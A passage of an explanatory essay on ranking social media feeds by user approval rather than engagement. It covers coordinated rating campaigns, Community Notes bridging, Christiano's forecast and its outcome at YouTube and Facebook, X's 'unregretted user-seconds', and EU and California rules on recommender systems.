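Some users coordinate their ratings to correct what they see as a fault in the ranking. On TikTok, readers have organised to engage with books by marginalised authors, whom they believe the algorithm holds back. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies when this works. In its survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had engaged with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw.

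The model concerns recommenders that infer one person's tastes from other people's. Such a system looks for broad patterns in the ratings and ignores weak ones, which may be noise. A small group's unusual tastes form a weak pattern, so the system may ignore them and recommend whatever is popular.

Ratings from mainstream readers can help a system serve readers with niche tastes. Suppose a hundred mainstream readers each rate a popular book 1, and four other readers each rate a niche book 1. The strength of a rating pattern is its singular value, which for these separate groups is the square root of the number of readers, so the two patterns have strengths of 10 and 2. If the system ignores patterns weaker than 4, it learns nothing about the four readers. If 50 of the mainstream readers also rate the niche book 0.9, the weaker pattern's strength rises to 4.4. The system no longer ignores this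 pattern, and all 104 readers get the book they prefer.

If the false rating is below about 0.77, the pattern stays too weak, and if it is above 1, the system predicts that the 50 helpers like the niche book best and recommends it to them too. Fedorova and colleagues prove that if the groups' tastes differ enough, a suitable false rating improves recommendations without making anyone's worse. They also give an algorithm for finding one.

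The researchers also tried the tactic on data from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult titles, then altered its training data as if 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books were promoting ten niche ones. Recommendations for the readers of those niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of mainstream readers, so the test is better evidence of what the tactic could do than of what campaigns on TikTok achieve.

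Fedorova and colleagues point out that a platform which maximises engagement gains from these protests, because the helpers engage more than they otherwise would. A platform that ranked by approval would have a harder decision, because in the ratings data the book lovers would look much like Shadow of Ezra's subscribers: real people who arrive together and don't report their own tastes. A filter that detects coordination would stop both groups. The platform could remove the book lovers' reason to coordinate by surveying more people with unusual tastes, so that four readers don't need 50 others to exaggerate on their behalf.

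### Few notes, and late

Agreement across groups takes time to form. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, puts the median delay between a misleading post and a helpful note at more than 15 hours (*Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*, 2025). Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours. Most people who see a post do so within the first few hours. Precautions against manipulation add to the delay, since every note must wait at least 30 minutes for more ratings, and a note that looks unstable can wait up to three hours more.

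Most notes are never published. Of the notes written on X up to January 2025, 8.3 per cent reached "helpful" status, and Meta has reported about 6 per cent. The share on X fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025. One study that Truong and colleagues cite found that 74 per cent of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed the note, though many unpublished notes are no doubt poor or unnecessary.

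Their simulations suggest that a shortage of ratings is a large part of the problem. When every rater judged every note, the software failed to publish only 1.3 per cent of the good ones. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it missed around 40 per cent or more, even though all the raters were honest. These figures depend on assumptions about what raters are like, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Any defence that discards ratings would therefore leave more good notes unpublished.

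### From notes to whole feeds

Ranking a feed by agreement across groups needs far more ratings than Community Notes can supply. Volunteers on X cast 126.9 million ratings in four years, or about 69 per note. At about 69 ratings per post, covering the platform's 500 million daily posts would take more than 34 billion ratings a day.

A platform would therefore have to predict agreement, as the Diverse Approval method did with a language model in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. That test was inconclusive, but Stray and colleagues expect re-ranking to have a larger effect if a platform adopted it, partly because creators would then have a reason to change what they post.

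Predicting agreement from text leaves an attacker no votes to fake, and a score is ready as soon as someone publishes a post. But an attacker can instead write posts that fool the model. A false story about a vaccine, written in a warm and reasonable tone, might lead a language model to predict that both parties would value it, whereas real raters would have had a chance to check the facts. A platform could use predictions to rank new posts, then survey a random sample of readers from both parties about the posts that spread widely, while there is still time to change their ranking.

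### Bland posts and unwelcome truths

Critics of bridging worry that it would fill feeds with bland posts. If 75 per cent of people on each side approve of a pet video, it will outscore an essay on immigration that 90 per cent of one side and 50 per cent of the other approve of. A platform can reduce this problem by comparing political posts only with each other. Diverse Approval did something similar by replacing only political posts. Community Notes also provides some evidence that bridging can select content that isn't bland, such as notes telling readers that a popular post is misleading.

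A harder complaint to answer is that a bridging score can hide a truth that one side rejects. Note A's intercept is 0.235 whether it is a partisan jibe or an accurate statement about who won an election, because the formula's only information about accuracy is the ratings. If 95 per cent of left-leaning raters approve of the note, it still needs approval from about 53 per cent of right-leaning raters to appear. A side that refuses to accept a fact can therefore block a note that states it, even without fake accounts.

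Supporters of Community Notes reasonably reply that the veto makes people trust the notes. Readers on the right have some reason to believe a correction that other people on the right have endorsed. ISD calls this connection a "paradox of consensus" because the system may be unable to both deal with controversial posts and keep broad trust. Good sources can also persuade some opponents, and a note doesn't need to persuade all of them.

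That reply works better for notes than for feeds. If a note fails to win agreement across groups, the post stays up without a correction and readers are no worse off. If an accurate news report fails in a feed ranked by agreement, fewer people learn what happened. The false version that the other side prefers would also sink, which is some compensation, but readers would then see neither. A platform could use agreement only to raise posts. The accurate report would then keep its original score, but other posts could still move above it and push it down a feed of 35 posts.

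## Whether platforms would adopt approval as the objective

Christiano's 2016 post also predicted that Facebook and similar services would gradually move towards ranking by what users want to see. In the discussion of the post, a reader asked why a company that makes its money from advertising would do that.

Christiano expected platforms to start optimising for predicted approval fairly soon, for two reasons. First, companies like Facebook and Google care about their public image, and he thought that serving users' preferences would cost them little advertising revenue. If Google made the change and people understood the benefits, Facebook would look worse to its users and especially to the people it wanted to hire. Second, the companies' owners and engineers do some things simply because they think it makes the world better. In the long run, he expected such services to maximise total welfare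 and take a share of it, perhaps as a payment from users, and he was unsure only how long this would take.

The reader replied that Facebook cared mostly about engagement and advertising revenue, and would serve users' preferences only as far as this didn't significantly reduce either. Facebook must have expected the complaints about its feed for years, the reader argued, so its past behaviour was the best guide to its future behaviour. On the long run, the reader added that many economic models, including the standard model of monopoly, have equilibria that don't maximise welfare.

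### A forecast with a deadline

Christiano gave a probability above 50 per cent that within five years, by December 2021, a Google or Facebook service would survey users in detail about what content to display and "explicitly" optimise for their preferences.

Facebook has already surveyed people in detail about their feeds. In summer 2014 it began paying several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to come to an office every day and comment on their feeds as part of a "feed quality panel", according to a January 2016 Slate article excerpted in Carrigan's *the rise of human centred data science at facebook*. They wrote a short paragraph about every story, and said how much they liked it and what they would rather have seen. Facebook wanted to find the posts that people loved but didn't click on or like, which its software undervalued.

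Facebook paid a demographically representative sample of Americans to rate News Feed from home, according to SFist's *We All Work for Facebook* (2016). MarTech's *Facebook's Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide* reports that the panel had about 600 people before it expanded abroad in 2015. But Facebook also measured how every ranking change affected engagement, time spent and advertising revenue.

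The reader cited the Slate article as evidence that Facebook had tried something like Christiano's proposal and then backed off. That seems too strong, since Facebook's panel was still growing. But the panel's 600 people can't supply enough answers to train a model of a billion users' tastes. Engineers mainly used the panel to find out what to fix, so it met only the first half of the forecast.

YouTube came much closer within two months. Reuters' *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017), which Arab News published at length, describes a change that YouTube made in January 2017. YouTube was surveying nearly 10 per cent of its users, and one version of the survey asked whether a video they had watched in the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". YouTube used the answers to predict which videos people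 would rate among the best they had seen recently. It promoted those videos and gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But according to the same report, YouTube's chief goal was still to maximise viewing time.

YouTube later explained how it combines the two. It asks people to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts how viewers who weren't surveyed would rate videos, and YouTube tests its predictions against survey responses left out of the training data. In September 2021, three months before the forecast's deadline, Tubefilter (2021) quoted Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, as saying that satisfaction was the system's most important aim after "responsibility".

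Facebook moved more slowly. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Facebook, 2019) announced two ranking updates based on surveys, and that year the company also began asking people whether posts were worth their time. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, April 2021) announced tests of further questions, such as whether a post was inspiring and whether people wanted to see more or less about politics. Facebook would use the answers to rank posts, but engagement would remain "one of many types of signals".

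### What "explicitly" has to mean

Whether Christiano's forecast came true depends on what counts as explicitly optimising for preferences. If a company only has to deliberately include predicted survey answers in its ranking score, the forecast came true at YouTube almost at once and at Facebook by 2019. If the survey answers have to count for more than anything else, the forecast came true only if YouTube's account is accurate. Mozilla disputes that account, arguing that the evidence suggests YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, and outsiders can't settle the matter without knowing the weights in the ranking score. If the answers have to be the only target, the forecast failed, because neither company has claimed to have dropped engagement.

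Christiano's wording didn't rule out targets besides approval, so the first reading is the fairest and he deserves credit for the forecast. But the reader doubted that platforms would adopt the full proposal, which had no term for engagement, and that doubt has also held up.

The position in 2026 is much the same. YouTube's *Recommendations* page lists satisfaction surveys alongside viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes and subscriptions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how users would answer the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta uses the model to find candidate videos and to rank them, giving those with high predictions a "modest boost" and moving those with low predictions down. In tests on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and low ones fell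 by 6.8 per cent.

Content can match someone's interests without earning their approval. A person who likes cat videos may not approve of being shown a tenth one. Meta also reports that every use of the model it tried and deployed improved its main measure of retention. This supports using surveys, but it doesn't show what Meta would do if a use of the model pleased people and made them visit less.

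### The "bad for the world" experiment

Facebook faced roughly that choice in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times article (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), describes experiments that the company's engineers called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. Facebook had asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad, and moved those posts down the feed.

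People saw less objectionable content, but they opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watch the number of these visits, which the company calls sessions. According to an internal summary, the fall in sessions led the team to try a different approach. In a second experiment, Facebook demoted more posts, but each less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, sessions and time spent didn't fall, and the company approved this version.

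The question was whether a post was good for the world, so a reader might have approved of seeing a post and still called it bad. But predicted approval uses the same method and has the same commercial problem. The article gives no figures for the fall in sessions, so it is unclear how large a loss Facebook refused to accept. A company spokesman said that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

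An invented formula shows how much weight such a company could give predicted approval without lowering retention. Suppose adding predicted approval to the score with a weight of k changes retention by 0.4k − 0.2k² per cent. Retention peaks at k = 1, where it is up 0.2 per cent, returns to its starting level at k = 2, and is down 0.6 per cent at k = 3. A company that cares only about retention would choose a weight of 1. One that also cares about pleasing its users, its public image or the wishes of its staff could double that weight without retention falling below its starting level. It would go above 2 only if it were willing to lose users.

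Facebook's second experiment fits the middle case, because the company accepted a change that did some good without reducing visits. The reader's claim that business sets a limit looks right, but platforms may be able to improve a good deal before they reach it.

### Revenue and retention

Advertising revenue and retention don't always rise together. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes an internal test from February 2018 in which a researcher almost entirely switched off the feed's ranking. People's experience got worse, but Facebook made more money. One plausible reason is that people had to scroll past more advertisements to find something they wanted.

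If the company had cared only about revenue in the next few weeks, it would have left the ranking off. Keeping it makes sense if platforms care most about whether people come back, as Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement*. The reader's objection is therefore stronger when it refers to long-term use. A company may well accept less advertising income for a feed that people like better, but it has much less reason to accept losing users.

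### Public image can push either way

Christiano expected platforms' concern for their public image to favour users' preferences, and this seems to have happened in April 2021. AFP's report on Facebook's survey announcement, published in The Star as *Facebook wants users' responses to improve feeds* (2021), described the announcement as the latest move to quell concerns about the company's algorithms. Moehring (2023) adds in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* that platforms have to weigh engagement against the quality of what they promote, because advertisers worry about their brands and policymakers are watching.

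Advertisers and policymakers may object to posts that users enjoy. In 2017 YouTube's executives conceded that using their satisfaction survey to recommend videos could spread misinformation. If someone said that a video calling the moon landing a hoax was among the best they had watched that week, YouTube would recommend it more widely. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, told Reuters that users "are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth".

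YouTube now overrules its surveys in such cases. Human evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate, intolerant or harmful, and a model trained on their judgements applies them across the site. According to YouTube, when it began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans watched 70 per cent less of them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. The company says that most viewers don't want these videos and that advertisers often avoid them, which made the decision easier. Even so, public criticism pushed YouTube away from ranking by approval alone. A company worried about its image will be wary of surveys when users like something that outsiders condemn, though it will gladly use them to remove what users dislike.

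### What staff could and couldn't change

Employees did much of what Christiano hoped they would. Jim McFadden, a software engineer at YouTube, thought of measuring satisfaction after he watched a speech by the author David Foster Wallace and noticed that YouTube's data didn't record how much he had liked it. He also worried that many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights and make-up tutorials were a waste. At Facebook, engineers and data scientists built the "bad for the world" model.

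Facebook's employees had less influence over which changes lasted. After the US election in November 2020, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers. Some staff asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of removing harmful material, said that Facebook had never planned to make the change permanent. In a staff survey that month, about half of employees thought Facebook had a positive impact on the world, down from roughly three quarters earlier in the year, and fewer intended to stay. Christiano was probably right that an unpopular feed makes it harder to keep good people, but that didn't change Facebook's decision.

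Politics was another constraint, besides revenue. Facebook staff proposed a tool called "correct the record", which would have told people when they had interacted with false news and sent them to a fact-check. Maria would need that information to revise her opinion of the Christmas lights story. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives vetoed the tool because they feared that most of the notices would concern right-wing websites. Rosen disputed this and said that the tool hadn't worked as well as hoped. If the sources are right, a platform could be willing to ask for people's reflective approval but withhold, for political reasons, the facts they need to reflect.

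### Whether the market would get there anyway

Some invented prices illustrate Christiano's long-run argument. Suppose an engagement feed is worth $6 a month to a user and earns the platform $5 from advertisers, while an approval feed is worth $10 and earns $3. Together, the user and the platform get $11 from the engagement feed and $13 from the approval feed. If the platform charges $3 for the approval feed, it makes $6 instead of $5, and the user is left with $7 instead of $6. A company that wants more profit should therefore offer the approval feed.

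If the platform can't charge, however, it keeps the engagement feed, which earns $5 in advertising per user, compared with $3 for the approval feed. Charging may not fully solve the problem either. Suppose half of users would pay an extra $4 for the approval feed and half would pay only $2.50. Both amounts exceed the $2 of advertising that the platform would lose, so ideally everyone would switch. But the platform can't tell the two groups apart. After subtracting the lost advertising, a $4 fee earns $2 from each user in the first group, or an average of $1 across all users. A $2.50 fee earns only 50 cents per user. The platform therefore charges $4 and half of its users stay with the worse feed, which is the standard monopoly problem.

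A competitor might offer the approval feed for less, but people can't easily leave a service that all their friends use, and they would also have to realise that the other feed would be better for them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants reported higher well-being, and afterwards they used Facebook much less and valued it less. If people overvalue a service while they are using it, the amount they would pay is a poor measure of how much it benefits them, and companies that compete for their money needn't make them better off. The bargain between a platform and its users also leaves out other people it affects, such as those mocked in Maria's joke.

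The market could still move towards Christiano's equilibrium if subscriptions replaced advertising and people could take their friends with them to another service. Neither condition holds for the large platforms now, so the reader's argument is stronger on this point.

### Unregretted user-seconds

In January 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote that the platform's goal was "to maximize unregretted user-seconds", which sounds close to optimising for approval. He also wrote that negative posts were increasing the time people spent on X without increasing unregretted time. Social Media Today reproduces the posts.

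The aim of maximising unregretted time would affect X's rankings if X measured regret. Suppose a user spends ten minutes on political quarrels and regrets half of that time, then spends six minutes on explainers and regrets 5 per cent of it. Quarrels would rank higher on total time, by ten minutes to six, but explainers would rank higher on unregretted time, by 5.7 minutes to 5. To measure unregretted time, X would have to ask people what they regretted or find behaviour that reliably indicates it.

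The figures and documents that X has published give no sign that it does either. In January 2024 Musk posted a graph of total user-seconds, which averaged 360.7 billion over seven days (Robison, 2024, *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter*). The documentation that X (2026) released with its code in May lists fifteen predicted actions, none of which is a survey answer. The closest to regret are tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting, but someone who loses an hour to an argument and wishes they hadn't may do none of these. The weights reported from the August release are also for user actions.

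Musk once asked his followers in a poll whether their feeds had improved on this measure over six months. Gizmodo reports that 49.5 per cent said they had, but the percentages it gives add up to more than 100, and people who answer Musk's polls are not a random sample.

In October 2026 Musk announced a model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and another that finds posts they will read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that an outrageous claim can hold attention just as well as a useful explanation. The chart Musk shared with the announcement showed "daily user active seconds" and didn't mention regret. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that nobody has independently verified the chart.

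Even if X did measure unregretted seconds, the total would favour long posts, as YouTube's valued watchtime favours long videos. A friend's two-line message that his father has died would add only the five seconds it takes to read, while a pleasant but forgettable video might add a hundred times as many.

### Letting people describe their feed

Platforms can also let users state their preferences directly. In June 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, showed a prototype in which a user types a request and Grok turns it into adjustable sliders that set the share of the feed for topics such as science, gaming and sport. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) reports that Bier said X hadn't worked out whether people can express what they want through such controls, or whether X could turn their settings into a feed that matches. He also wasn't sure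 whether X should show news of an earthquake or a terrorist attack to someone who had opted out of news.

X already offers Custom Timelines and a tool that hides chosen topics for 24 hours. Bier said these help "power users", and few other people adjust controls.

Controls like these do not replace predicted engagement as the objective. If Maria sets politics to 10 per cent, X can still fill that tenth of her feed with the political posts most likely to make her reply. A written request, such as one for politics without insults, could do more, provided the system scored posts against it. The default objective would still determine the ranking for the many people who never write one.

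### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has two articles specifically about recommender systems. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others. Platforms must also describe any options users have for changing those parameters and, if they offer several ways of ordering content, let users switch between them easily. Article 27 doesn't prescribe the parameters, so a platform that ranked entirely by predicted replies could comply by saying so clearly.

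Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A chronological feed of followed accounts can meet this requirement. A feed that predicts Maria's approval from her past behaviour can't, because it profiles her just as an engagement feed does. A platform that ranked by predicted approval would therefore still have to offer a version without profiling.

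Courts have begun to enforce users' right to choose their feed. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a direct and simple way to choose a feed without profiling, and to stop the apps from undoing that choice. The court didn't tell Meta how to rank the feed that uses profiling.

The Act's rules on risk come closer to regulating the objective itself. The largest platforms have to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to users' mental well-being, and the Act names changes to recommender systems as one way to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission used these rules against TikTok, with a preliminary finding that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations made the app addictive. It suggested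 that TikTok adapt its recommender system, among other changes. The Commission did not specify what the system should optimise.

A California law restricts "addictive feeds" for children unless a parent consents. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it while the industry group NetChoice continued its challenge. The law defines such a feed mainly by its use of information about the user, so a feed that switched from predicted engagement to predicted approval would still meet the definition.

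None of these rules requires an approval objective. Articles 27 and 38 require disclosure and choice, California's law limits personalisation for children, and the EU's risk rules require platforms to reduce harm without specifying what their ranking systems should optimise. The risk rules may still give platforms a reason to measure approval. A company accused of addictive design could use delayed surveys to show that people were glad they had spent the time, and a regulator could ask for the same surveys if it suspected they weren't.
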